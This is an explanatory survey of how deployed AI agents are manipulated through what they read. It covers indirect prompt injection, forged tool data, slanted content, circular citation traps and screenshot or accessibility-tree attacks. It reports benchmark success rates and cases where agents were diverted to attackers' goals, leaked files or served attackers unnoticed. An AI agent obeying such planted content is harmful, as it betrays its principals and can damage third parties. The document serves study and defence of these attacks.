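# Manipulating deployed AI agents through their surroundings

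## What does it mean to manipulate an AI agent through its surroundings?

An AI agent is a software system that observes, decides and acts in repeated steps on someone's behalf. Most current agents run on a large language model, which is a program trained on huge amounts of text. The model takes in text, and often images, and writes a continuation. Ordinary software around the model gives it tools, such as a web browser or a payment form. The agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Its surroundings are everything it observes while working: web pages, screens, files, messages, the results its tools return, and the behaviour of others.

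Much of what an AI agent reads comes from strangers. Anyone who can post a product review, edit a shared document or publish a web page can put something in front of an agent, and what the agent reads affects what it does next. A third party manipulates an agent through its surroundings by changing what the agent observes in order to change what it does, without altering the agent itself. A third party here is anyone other than the agent's principal, developer or operator.

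### The agent's loop

The economists Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025) describe agents as market participants that can search, negotiate, communicate and transact on behalf of people. For example, suppose someone asks an agent to buy a coffee grinder for less than 80 dollars. The agent opens a shop's search page, reads the listings and clicks on one that fits. The click opens a page with the seller's description and customer reviews, which the agent also reads. It might then offer the seller 65 dollars, and the seller's own agent might counter with 74. The buyer's agent checks a rival product, then returns and pays.

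The principal takes no part after the first request. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, bases its definition of an agent on the same cycle, in which software prompts a model, uses the output to select and run an action, and includes the result in the next prompt.

*Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026) reported that 54% of adults had used AI for at least one shopping task, but only 23% trusted it to handle transactions for them.

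### Who attacks, and with what access

In security research, a threat model states who the attacker is and what they can and cannot do. *Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an unusually full one for StakeBench, a collection of 264 attack cases run in a working mock-up of an online shop. The user delegates a task, lets the agent pay with stored details, and cannot intervene afterwards. Sellers supply the listings, and the platform hosts the shop and stays neutral. The attacker is an outsider who, like an ordinary reviewer or seller, can write only reviews, the accompanying ratings, and product information.

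The attacker cannot change anything else, including the user's request, the agent's code, the payment system and the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions, placed ahead of the model's other input). The attacker also cannot add pop-up windows or buttons, or break into the browser. *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar boundary and explicitly rules out access to the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training that determine how the model responds.

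Wang and colleagues defend these limits by arguing that a test that lets the attacker rewrite the system prompt measures a danger that no real reviewer or seller poses. That argument seems right for a large marketplace, but the limits are too strict for the open web, where the attacker may own the whole page. *AI Agent Traps*, a March 2026 Google DeepMind paper by Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues, discusses websites that detect a visiting agent and serve it a page that looks the same as the human version but carries different content. An attack success rate (the share of test runs in which the attacker achieves their goal) therefore means little unless the reader knows which of these attackers the testers had in mind.

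Attackers differ in their motives as well as their access. Franklin and colleagues mention companies that want covert product endorsements, criminals after private data, and states that want to spread misinformation at scale. The victim is often the agent's principal, as NIST points out, but can be someone else. Some StakeBench attacks are designed to make the agent buy something or disclose a user's personal details. Others hurt a seller by using the buyer's agent to cancel orders or distort reviews, and a few are meant only to trap the agent in a loop.

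### The threat in symbols

Wang and colleagues also state the problem formally. Let $x$ be the user's task. At step $t$ the agent observes $o_t$, which might be the text of a page or a screenshot, and takes an action $a_t$, such as a click or a payment. It chooses the action from the history so far:

$$h_t = \{x, o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_t\}, \qquad a_t = \mathcal{A}(h_t).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the whole agent, including the model and the software around it. The environment $\mathcal{E}$ is the shop and everything on its pages. Each action changes $\mathcal{E}$ or moves the agent within it, which yields the next observation. The trajectory $\tau = \{o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_T, a_T\}$ is the full sequence of observations and actions up to the final step $T$. In the coffee-grinder example, $x$ is the request, $o_1$ is the search page, $a_1$ is the click on a listing, and $o_2$ is the page the click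 opens.

An attack through the surroundings does not change $x$ or $\mathcal{A}$. It replaces $\mathcal{E}$ with $\mathcal{E}'$, an environment that differs only in the places where the attacker could write. At some step the agent observes something it would not otherwise have observed, which may change the trajectory to $\tau'$. The history $h_t$ mixes the user's task with material from strangers, and the agent has no reliable way to treat the first as instructions and the second only as information. The history also accumulates, so a planted review that the agent reads at step 3 is still part of its input at step 9, unless the software trims older material.

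For comparison, Wang and colleagues include attacks that alter the task itself, giving the agent $(x', \mathcal{E})$ instead of the $(x, \mathcal{E}')$ it gets from attacks through content. Attackers with this stronger access succeeded in 77% to 92% of runs, depending on the agent, compared with 42% to 69% for attackers who could only plant content. The two groups of attacks used different templates, so the comparison is rough. Still, attackers keep much of their success rate without any access to the user's request. The agents ran on GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which newer models have since surpassed.

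Most of these attacks are indirect prompt injections, in which an attacker places instructions in content that an agent will read, so that the agent treats them as orders. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) calls this agent hijacking when the injection diverts the agent to a harmful task. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* describes how testers measure it. They give the agent a legitimate user task, put an attack in the data it will encounter during that task, and count a success if the agent completes the attacker's task.

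An attacker can also do without instructions. Steering without commands means changing an agent's choice through false or slanted information that contains no order at all. The formal statement from Zhan and colleagues covers this case well. An agent answers a query $q$ in an environment $e$, and the adversary turns $e$ into $e'$ so that

$$\mathcal{A}(q, e') \neq \mathcal{A}(q, e).$$

In one experiment, five agents judged factual claims with the help of ten retrieved passages. With no tampering, the agents were wrong 7.9% of the time. When one of the ten passages was a planted falsehood, 40.2% of their verdicts were wrong, not counting cases where an agent declined to give one. The models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old by now, so the effect may be larger or smaller in current agents.

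The attacker doesn't always need the agent to believe anything false, either. In another experiment, Zhan and colleagues added fake papers to a citation network so that the links led in circles. Most of the agents entered these loops and wasted about half of their allotted steps there before they escaped or ran out of time.

A manipulated agent often shows no visible failure at its job. Wang and colleagues score separately whether an attack achieved its goal and whether it disrupted the user's task. Attacks on users succeeded in about half of the runs, but the user's task suffered in fewer than one in five. They call a successful attack that leaves the task intact "stealthy parasitism". In our example, the principal would receive a coffee grinder for under 80 dollars and have no obvious reason to ask why the agent chose that one.

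### Jailbreaks and poisoned training data

Indirect prompt injection resembles two better-known attacks on AI systems, jailbreaking and data poisoning. NIST distinguishes the three by what the attacker controls. In a jailbreak, the attacker is usually the user, who needs only the ability to query the model and writes a prompt designed to get around the restrictions on its output. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and so changes the model before it is deployed. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a third party who leaves the model unchanged but controls a resource, such as a document or web page, that the model will take in while it is running.

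An injection can, however, contain the wording of a jailbreak. NIST lists jailbreaking among the techniques available to someone who plants text in a web page. The text may look the same as in an ordinary jailbreak, but the attacker and the victim are different people. The boundary with data poisoning is also blurred. Many agents look things up in a store of documents, and an attacker who slips a false document into the store is usually said to have "poisoned" it, though no training takes place. This counts as manipulation through the agent's surroundings. A false story that circulates online for long enough may mislead agents that find it by searching and later poison the training data of a new model.

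### Where selling ends and manipulation begins

Negotiation and advertising are harder to separate from manipulation, because their whole purpose is to change what the other side does.

Open bargaining is the easier of the two cases. In *BazaarBench* (2026), a simulated second-hand marketplace, the agents are instructed to write persuasive listings, counter weak offers and hold to their price floors. They must list only things they own or have legitimately bought. A buyer's agent facing such an opponent may well pay more than it had to, but the opponent is openly a seller, and nobody has tampered with anything.

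Harm to the principal is therefore a poor test of manipulation. In *When Agents Shop for You* (2026), buyer agents shopped for a consumer using a verbal description that contained no dollar amount. A seller's agent read only the transcript and estimated how much the consumer would be willing to pay. Across trials, its estimates rose almost exactly one dollar for each dollar of the true figure. A seller could profitably use these estimates against the buyer without planting anything false. This is a serious privacy problem, but it isn't manipulation through the surroundings, because the buyer agent's surroundings are what they appear to be.

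Advertising is harder to classify. Franklin and colleagues define a trap as content engineered specifically to misdirect or exploit an AI agent. One of their examples is a text that calls a product "the industry-standard solution", because, they say, such confident phrasing biases a model's summary. But copywriters have long used such phrases on human readers. If the phrase counts as an attack, so does most marketing, and Franklin and colleagues concede that traps are often "indistinguishable from benign persuasive language". The formula from Zhan and colleagues doesn't separate attacks from marketing either, since an honest price cut also changes the environment and the agent's answer.

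A seller that describes a grinder accurately and flatteringly in its own listing is just selling. If it claims the grinder has steel parts when they are plastic, that is false advertising, which would deceive a person as readily as an agent. If it adds text that no human visitor will see, ordering agents to choose this product over the others, that is indirect prompt injection, even though the seller had the right to edit the listing. Ordinary hacking can usually be identified by a break-in, but here the attacker may have a valid account.

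Some published attacks fall between these cases. Wang and colleagues took three pack sizes of the same soft drink and added false promotional cues to the picture of the one that the agent chose least often. They left the text, ratings and page layout unchanged. The agent's choice of that pack rose from 10% to 76.67%, and a low rating reduced it to 23.33%. They present this as injection through an image, but it could equally be called a misleading advertisement.

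The persuasive style of a text doesn't reveal much either, and the most effective manipulation may be the kind that looks most like a normal sales pitch. Zhan and colleagues wrote their false passages in several registers and found that plain, news-agency prose misled agents more often (54.8%) than formal prose full of citations (42.4%). In StakeBench, attacks that pushed a purchase succeeded 71% and 79% of the time on the two agent systems when the product was of the kind the user already wanted, but only around 30% of the time when it came from another category.

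Franklin and colleagues suggest that regulation should distinguish "passive adversarial examples", which an agent misreads because of its own limits, from active traps. The distinction makes sense, but it depends heavily on intent, and they admit that it is difficult to trace an agent's behaviour to a particular piece of content. It is easier to check whether the content contains instructions for the agent and whether it differs from what a human visitor would see. Either is good evidence of manipulation. Falsehood is a third sign, but establishing it takes outside knowledge. There is no settled rule for content that is visible and true as far as it goes, but slanted. It seems more honest to treat such content as persuasion unless there is a further reason not to.

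### Six classes of trap

*AI Agent Traps* offers the broadest map of these attacks so far. Franklin and colleagues sort them by the part of the agent's work that the attacker goes after:

- Content injection traps go after perception, with commands in parts of a page that software reads and people do not see.
- Semantic manipulation traps go after reasoning, by means of slanted wording, framing or context and without an overt command.
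- Cognitive state traps go after memory and learning, by corrupting the documents an agent consults, the notes it keeps or the examples it learns from as it works.
- Behavioural control traps go after action, with explicit commands that lead an agent to drop its safety rules, send out private data or start up helper agents that serve the attacker.
- Systemic traps go after groups of agents, and exploit the way that similar agents react alike to the same signal or to each other.
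- Human-in-the-loop traps turn the agent on the person who supervises it, for instance by wearing that person down with requests for approval.

The paper acknowledges that its classes overlap. For example, a hidden line of text that makes an agent leak a password is both a content injection trap, because of how it reached the agent, and a behavioural control trap, because of what it made the agent do.

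The evidence for the six classes is also uneven. Franklin and colleagues write that the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes "represent a more theoretical attack surface", which they expect to emerge as economies of agents grow. But according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin wrote on X that the attacks "aren't theoretical" and that every type has a documented proof of concept.

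The two statements are compatible only if "documented" is read broadly. For groups of agents, the paper relies partly on related cases, such as the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010, which it traces to a large automated sell order and not to planted information, and an attack on navigation apps in which fake drivers simulated traffic jams. A closer example is an experiment in which simulated false agents pushed a group towards a wrong consensus. But the paper describes one of its systemic traps, in which harmless-looking fragments combine into an attack, as "more hypothetical", and that caution is the better guide.

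### Turning one agent, or misleading many

When several agents deal with each other, an attacker can interfere with their relations in two quite different ways.

An attacker can redirect a single agent against another. A buyer's agent reads a planted review and cancels its order or leaves a damaging rating, and the seller's side bears the loss. In the notation above, one agent faces $\mathcal{E}'$ while the others still face $\mathcal{E}$. StakeBench tested something close to this case, and attacks aimed at sellers succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs, more often than those aimed at users. However, the sellers were entries in a shop and had no agents that could respond.

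The alternative is to change what a whole group of agents believes, meaning only what they treat as true when they act. Every agent observes the same altered information, such as a fabricated financial report or a doctored index of consumer demand. Each may obey its principal and reason sensibly from the false premise, and the damage comes from all of them doing so together. Because the altered information contains no hidden commands, a filter that looks for them would not detect it.

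These attacks can also cause different kinds of failure. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) distinguishes between miscoordination (agents with shared goals fail to cooperate), conflict (between agents with different goals), and collusion (agents cooperate when they should not, as in price fixing). Redirecting one agent most naturally leads to conflict. A false belief shared by all the agents could plausibly lead to any of the three, including collusion, so an attacker might want the agents to cooperate more.

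Tests like those above provide good evidence that one agent can be redirected. Experiments with several agents are needed to find out whether agents' willingness to cooperate depends on what they are told. No laboratory result can establish that an outsider has deliberately steered relations between agents in real use, because that requires evidence of an actual incident. In its February 2025 report, the Cooperative AI Foundation judged that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

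The two kinds of interference can also overlap, because one agent's visible behaviour is part of other agents' surroundings. If a redirected agent starts cancelling orders, sellers' agents may become warier of buyers in general, even though the attacker planted nothing in front of them.

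## Why can content that an agent only reads change what it does?

To use the words of a product review, an agent has to pass them to the model that picks its next action, so the words can affect that action. A web browser can display the same review without the words having any effect on the browser.

### One sequence of tokens

Suppose the shopping agent is about to choose between two coffee grinders. Its software combines the developer's standing instructions, the user's request, the record of the agent's actions so far and the text of the current page into one long text. It then splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model uses a single lookup table to replace each token with a list of numbers, so the word "buy" gets the same numbers whether the user typed it or a stranger wrote it in a review.

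The numbers pass through many layers. In each layer a mechanism called attention updates every position with a weighted mixture of information from the text so far. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, split this mixture into two sums. For a position $c$ that feeds into a decision, such as whether to use a tool, and leaving out the layer numbers,

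$$\tilde{h}_c = \sum_{j \in T} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j + \sum_{j \in U} \alpha_{cj} W_V h_j.$$

Here $T$ is the set of positions that hold trusted text and $U$ is the set that hold untrusted text. The numbers at position $j$ are $h_j$, $W_V$ is a matrix learned in training, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight that position $c$ gives to position $j$. The layer uses the same matrix in both sums and adds the results. If every weight in the second sum were zero, planted text couldn't affect the decision, but the agent couldn't compare the grinders either.

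After processing its input, the model produces probabilities for the next token. Some tokens form words for the user, and others form an action, such as a click or a payment. Text that shifts these probabilities can therefore change the action.

Developers insert special markers that show where the user's words begin or where a tool's output ends, and they train the model to rank these sources by authority. This ranking is called the instruction hierarchy. But the markers enter the same sequence as everything else, and the model follows the ranking only through training, with no separate mechanism to enforce it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes delimiters and role labels as useful engineering practice that does "not create a hard security boundary".

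### From hidden orders to social engineering

The term "prompt injection" dates from 2022, when the attacker was usually the user. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) pointed out that once a model retrieves documents, the attacker can be someone else. The paper named this indirect prompt injection and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, which could read the page open in the user's browser. Instructions on that page affected the chatbot even when the user could not see them. The researchers also built test applications on GPT-4 and listed what an attacker might do with them, from stealing data to spreading an injection from one email assistant to the next. They demonstrated attacks but did not report success rates. The paper's lasting contribution is its comparison of reading retrieved text to running a stranger's code.

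Crude attacks from that period work much less well now. According to OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), an attacker could once add direct instructions to a Wikipedia article, and models that visited the page would often follow them. As models became harder to fool, attackers adopted techniques from social engineering, which con artists use to deceive people. A 2025 example was an email that looked like a routine follow-up on a staffing matter and claimed that the reader's AI assistant was already authorised to handle employee data. The attack worked in half of the tests.

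### How a model tells who is speaking

A good disguise can change how a model treats an email, even though the label still shows that the email came from outside. This shouldn't happen if models learn to rank sources. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, examined the internal workings of models to find out why it does. They took ordinary passages from the web and wrapped each one in five different role markers, including those for the user, for tool output and for the model's own reasoning. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal numbers as input, to identify which marker surrounded a passage. The wording was the same under every marker, so the probe could detect only differences caused by the markers.

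In a short conversation about gardening, the probe gave the model's reasoning an average probability of 85% of being reasoning when the correct markers were in place, 83% when there were no markers, and 85% when the whole conversation was marked as the user's words. The model was evidently identifying its reasoning by style rather than by the markers. Across four models, text written in the style of a user still scored 76% to 88% as user text when it was labelled as tool output. A command planted in a web page also reaches an agent as user-style text labelled as tool output.

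Attacks succeed more often when this confusion is greater. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file, Ye and colleagues kept the command constant and varied the text around it. The success rate was 2% when the command scored lowest on the probe's measure of similarity to user text, and 70% when it scored highest. This is a correlation, but another of their experiments suggests that the confusion is a cause. When they reworded attacks that imitated a model's own reasoning, removing the style but keeping the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%. They used the probes on models with 20 to 120 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently.

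### Forged data

An agent's model needs facts to carry out its instructions, so an attacker who forges those facts can change what the agent does, even if the model never mistakes a stranger's text for an instruction. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, observe that a tool's output mixes trusted data, such as the sender's address supplied by a mail program, with untrusted data, such as the body of the email, where anyone can write anything. In their attacks, text in the untrusted part imitates the tool's own records, and the model treats it as trusted data.

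They describe the difference from ordinary injection in symbols. Let $I$ be the instructions, $D_T$ the trusted data, $D_U$ the untrusted data and $D_A$ the attacker's text, with $\Vert$ for "joined to". In an instruction injection, the model responds almost as if the attacker's text belonged to its instructions:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I \Vert D_A, (D_T, D_U)).$$

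In a data injection, it responds as if that text belonged to the trusted data:

$$\mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T, D_U \Vert D_A)) \approx \mathrm{LLM}(I, (D_T \Vert D_A, D_U)).$$

On an agent that ran on GPT-5.2, instruction injections succeeded 0.2% of the time and data injections 49.1% of the time. A filter built to catch injected instructions flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections. A second safeguard, which checked whether the agent's actions fitted the user's request, allowed 94 of the 108 data injections because the agent was still doing what the user had asked, only with false data. Some of the gap in success rates may reflect developers' familiarity with the instruction injections, which came from a benchmark that has been public since 2024, while the data injections were new.

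Choi and colleagues also reproduced the problem in commercial products. For example, coding agents including Claude Code and Codex mistook a stranger's comment for advice from a software project's maintainer. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google acknowledged the reports.

### Steering without commands

The attacker's text can work without passing for something else. In the notation above, $D_A$ can stay inside $D_U$, where the agent correctly treats it as a stranger's review, and still change what the agent buys, because the agent is supposed to take reviews into account.

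Sellers have long used the same methods on people. Framing presents a fact in its most favorable form, so "nineteen out of twenty owners had no trouble" makes a grinder sound better than "one in twenty broke down". False authority attributes a claim to a trustworthy source, such as a testing laboratory, that never made it. Anchoring shows the agent one number before it judges another, so a crossed-out price of $190 makes $78 look cheap. Confident writing leaves out the doubts that a careful writer would mention.

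A filter that searches for instructions to the agent, or for phrasing familiar from earlier attacks, misses all of these because they contain neither. A slanted review consists of ordinary statements about a grinder, and an honest review might contain most of the same sentences. The filter cannot examine the grinder to check whether the statements are true. OpenAI concedes that spotting a well-made attack becomes "the same very difficult problem as detecting a lie", often without the context needed to do it. A stricter filter would not help much, since it would also discard honest, enthusiastic reviews.

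### False passages and false trails

Zhan and colleagues ran the most detailed test of manipulation without orders in their April 2026 study of adversarial environments, with about 11,000 runs on five agents. They placed a program between each agent and its tools to alter what the tools returned. The program supplied the false passages and the circular trails of fake papers described in the previous section. The trails served as navigational traps within a network of 9,878 real papers.

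When one passage in ten was false, 40.2% of verdicts were wrong. The figure rose to 55.8% with three false passages and only to 57.9% with five, so an attacker gains little by adding more than three. Zhan and colleagues expected authoritative language to work best, but plain news prose succeeded, so sounding authoritative evidently doesn't guarantee success. Text written as a rumour did worst, at 36.9%. They did not test anchoring.

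The researchers also compared pairs of statements that made the same claim with different degrees of confidence, such as "results suggest" and "results prove". Agents wrongly rejected 14.5% of true claims in the cautious version and 6.8% in the confident one. On false claims the wording made little difference, with error rates of 43.1% and 45.7%. If the effect is real, an attacker could make agents more likely to reject a true finding by restating it with more caution than it deserves. But the evidence is thin. The whole difference comes from Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed none and Qwen2.5 tended the opposite way. The published percentages also correspond to only about ten wrong verdicts for the cautious version and five for the confident one, across all the agents.

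Some agents entered the traps in almost every run (96.1% for Qwen2.5 and 94.6% for GPT-4o). Agents wasted 44% to 73% of their step budget inside, according to the study's results section, though its conclusion gives 49% to 73%. The 44% figure is for GPT-4o. Longer loops wasted no more than short ones. Even fakes with obvious anomalies caught agents in 26.4% of runs, compared with 55.4% for the most convincing fakes.

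The low figure for Llama 3 in the table below is misleading because the agent retrieved a paper and followed a reference in only 8 of its 450 runs. It entered the trap in 7 of those 8. Zhan and colleagues sensibly count such an agent as untested. They later repeated the experiment on five newer agents, which make up the lower half of the table.

| Agent | Wrong verdicts when half the passages were false | Runs that entered a trap |
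|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 94.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36.2% | 25.3% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55.3% | 5.6% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 76.2% | 96.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.2% | 74.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26.3% | 58.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39.1% | 51.1% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 46.5% | 99.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48.1% | 83.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 52.4% | 71.4% |

The newer agents were better at judging claims, with an average of 42.5% wrong verdicts against 58.4% for the older ones. They entered traps in 72.7% of runs on average, the same as the older agents excluding Llama 3, but wasted a smaller share of their steps in traps, 35.9% on average.

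Zhan and colleagues conclude that resisting false content and resisting traps are separate abilities. They trained a statistical model to predict from the features of a run whether a false passage would succeed, then used it to predict which runs would fall into traps, and did the same in reverse. The predictions scored 0.55 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. This is probably because false passages change the agent's verdict, while traps change where it goes next. An agent can doubt everything a fake paper says and still open the next paper on its reference list. The success of false passages depended mostly on features of the writing, such as hedging, while the success of traps depended on habits such as how readily the agent followed references.

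The explanation is plausible, but the table doesn't support the further claim in the study's summary that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. With Llama 3 excluded, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on both tests and Qwen2.5 did worst on both. Among the newer agents, the two that made the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the fewest traps. The results do indicate that a good score on one test doesn't guarantee a good score on the other, since Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best verdicts of all ten agents but still entered most of the traps. All of the trap experiments used citation networks and gave the agents no independent source to check against, so a shopping agent that can compare several shops might do better.

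### Is the weakness inherent?

Some security experts think that language models will always be open to such attacks. David C argues this in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which he wrote in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, where he is a technical director. In SQL injection, an older attack, text typed into a web form reaches a database as a command. Developers learned to prevent it by sending the command and the data separately, so that the database never runs the data. David C sees no equivalent for language models, in which "there is only ever 'next token'". He calls a model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a trusted assistant that an outsider can always trick into misusing its powers. Also in December, Fortune (2025) quoted OpenAI as writing that prompt injection was "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

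Pant and colleagues offer a proof. Their standard is that a model's decisions about refusing, using tools or writing to memory should depend only on what an untrusted text means, and never on how someone has encoded it. They prove that a model which processes trusted and untrusted text together, with no enforced separation, cannot guarantee this. One step concerns how well anyone could tell from the model's internal numbers $Z$ whether a piece of text was trusted. If both kinds are equally common, the lowest possible error rate is

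$$P_e^{\star} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_{Z \mid \text{trusted}}, P_{Z \mid \text{untrusted}})\bigr),$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 if the two kinds of text look identical inside the model and 1 if they never overlap. A distance of 0.98 would leave an error rate of 1%.

The theorem has several limits. Some overlap is certain at the model's input, because both kinds of text contain words like "the". But Pant and colleagues only assume that there is overlap in the later layers, where the model has taken context into account. Measurements by Ye and colleagues make that assumption reasonable for current models, but they don't show that it must hold for future ones. The theorem also uses an absolute standard, so a model that failed once in a billion attempts would violate it. The proof doesn't cover designs that keep the two kinds of text apart by construction, or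 that leave decisions about tools to a separate program.

*The Defense Trilemma* (2026) finds a similar limit for filters that rewrite text before the model sees it. If such a filter leaves every safe text unchanged and always rewrites similar texts in similar ways, it must also leave unchanged some text exactly on the border between safe and unsafe. This limit concerns borderline cases, and it doesn't apply to a filter that blocks documents, because blocking doesn't meet the second condition.

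Training models to resist attacks has produced strong measured results. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI trained an attacking model against a group of defending models, so that each side had to keep improving, and used the resulting attacks to train GPT-5.6. The attacker then succeeded less than 4% of the time against GPT-5.6 in scenarios held out from training. GPT-5.6 also resisted every attack in a collection written by human testers. On a much smaller scale, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *CoER*, trained an agent against an adapting attacker and cut the attack success rate from 41.3% to 0.2%. The Decoder reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios.

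A public competition with 464 participants also suggests that training matters. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports that attack success rates in the competition ranged from 0.5% to 8.5% across 13 models, and that a model's family and training explained its resistance better than its general ability did.

It is less clear what the models have learned. Ye and colleagues argue that they have memorised the look of known attacks without getting any better at telling who is speaking. Several results fit that view:

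- *TRACER* (2026) took a model trained to resist attacks in follow-up messages and presented the same attacks as retrieved documents. The success rate rose from 18% to 53%. Training on documents as well brought a small model's rate down from 65.5% to 6.1%, so the gap was fixable, but only once someone had thought of it.
- Claude Opus 4.6 stopped all 200 attempts in a coding environment, VentureBeat reported in 2026. When it worked through a graphical interface without extra safeguards, 17.8% of single attempts got through, and by the 200th attempt the figure was 78.6%.
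- More training data can even do harm. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands*, reported that training on more injections left agents easier to hijack, and warned that a large collection may consist of one attack repeated many times.

Wallace and colleagues also write that "robustness remains far from solved". GPT-5.6 resisted between 50% and 89% of the hardest attacks they had held back from training, though scoring errors kept any model from reaching 100%. Cross (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*, reports an OpenAI figure for that later model which means that roughly one indirect injection in 35 succeeded.

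The two sides are partly answering different questions. The proofs are about guarantees, while the training results are about how often attacks succeed. A low success rate is valuable even without a guarantee, but how valuable depends on how often an attacker can try. If each attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, the probability of at least one success in 200 attempts would be $1 - 0.995^{200}$, or about 63%. The figures for Opus 4.6 show that real attempts are not independent, because with an independent 17.8% chance per attempt, at least one success would have been nearly certain long before the 200th. Still, an attacker who can post reviews all day can make many attempts.

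On this evidence, models are vulnerable to instruction injection when they process all their input together and also make the final decision about what the agent does. Calling the weakness "inherent in language models" is therefore too strong. Training has made it much smaller, and other designs could in principle remove it, though they would make the agent somewhat less useful.

None of that would solve the problem of steering without commands. A model that always knew who had written each sentence would still have to decide whether to believe the review. Developers teach agents to rely on outside sources so that they invent fewer facts, but this reliance exposes the agents to anyone who can alter those sources. Zhan and colleagues call this a "Grounding Paradox". Better judgement can reduce the problem, as the newer agents' verdicts suggest, but people with excellent judgement still get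 deceived when all the evidence they see is false.

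## How have web pages and screenshots been used against agents?

A person visiting a website sees the page as displayed. An agent may receive a screenshot of that display, the page's code or a text outline of the page, depending on how its developer built it. Each format gives an attacker different ways to manipulate the agent.

### Three versions of the same page

A browser receives a web page as code, mostly in a language called HTML, and draws the page from it. The code contains the text that people see and a good deal that they don't, such as programmers' comments, descriptions for search engines, and passages hidden by the page's styling. An agent that reads the raw code reads all of this.

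Many agents read a page's accessibility tree instead of its code. Browsers build this outline for screen readers, the programs that read pages aloud to blind people. It lists the headings, links and buttons with their labels, and it is much shorter than the code, so it takes a model less computation to process. It also drops most of the layout, so an agent may not know that a sentence was in small print or inside an advertisement. It includes labels that sighted visitors never see, such as the written description of an image. Android phones offer agents a similar outline of the open app.

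A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees, and text hidden in the code doesn't appear in it. But models process pixels differently from the human eye, and colour changes too slight for a person to notice can alter how a model interprets the image. The page may also have changed between the screenshot and the agent's click. Many developers give the agent both the accessibility tree and a screenshot with numbered boxes drawn around the clickable items.

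In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) tried page code, accessibility trees and screenshots, separately and together, and saw very little difference in attack success rates. They planted their text in ordinary visible fields, though, so the comparison doesn't tell us much about hidden text. Working from screenshots may make agents safer against hidden text, since an attacker has fewer places to hide it from the user.

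An agent also cannot protect itself by checking the screenshot against the interface text. A stranger's text message normally appears in both, because the phone produces both from the same message. *MobileInject* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 108 test cases on an Android emulator, with the same planted content in the screenshot, the interface text, or both. It reports that attacks were stronger when the two channels agreed, and it included controls to separate this effect from repetition. Many of the cases share tasks and goals, so there are fewer than 108 independent tests.

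### Posts, comments and profiles

Early tests often let the attacker control the whole page, but an attacker with that much control has little need to hijack an agent. Someone who owns a shop's checkout form, for example, can collect credit card numbers directly. *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) gave the attacker only the abilities of an ordinary user on working copies of Reddit and of GitLab, a site where programmers share projects. The attacker could write a post or comment but couldn't change the layout, add pop-ups or edit anyone else's words.

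In these tests, the user wants something small, such as a thumbs-up on a post, while the attacker wants to do real damage, such as deleting a project, taking over an account or harassing another user. Each agent faced 84 test cases, which combined 21 attacker goals with two user tasks on each site and two forms of injection.

Evtimov and colleagues scored each case in two ways. A language model read the agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the agent had left the user's task for the attacker's. A program then checked the final state of the site to see whether the attacker's task had been completed. Depending on the agent, attacks diverted it in 17% to 86% of cases, but no agent finished the attacker's task in more than 17%. An agent on OpenAI's o1 had the highest rates of both (85.7% and 16.7%). Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which worked from screenshots, was diverted in 53.6% of cases and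 finished the attacker's task in 3.6%.

Evtimov and colleagues reviewed one set of GPT-4o runs by hand to find where the attacks failed. In nearly half, the agent's first action after reading the planted text served the attacker. In some runs the agent then went back to the user's request. In others it clicked on irrelevant things while its reasoning showed it was still pursuing the attacker's goal. The researchers call this "security by incompetence".

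An agent's failure to finish attacks is not a reliable defense. Going by the percentages, the o1 agent finished 14 of the 72 attacks that diverted it, while the GPT-4o agent that read the accessibility tree finished 1 of 27. If agents improve only by making fewer mistakes, they will finish more of the attacks that divert them.

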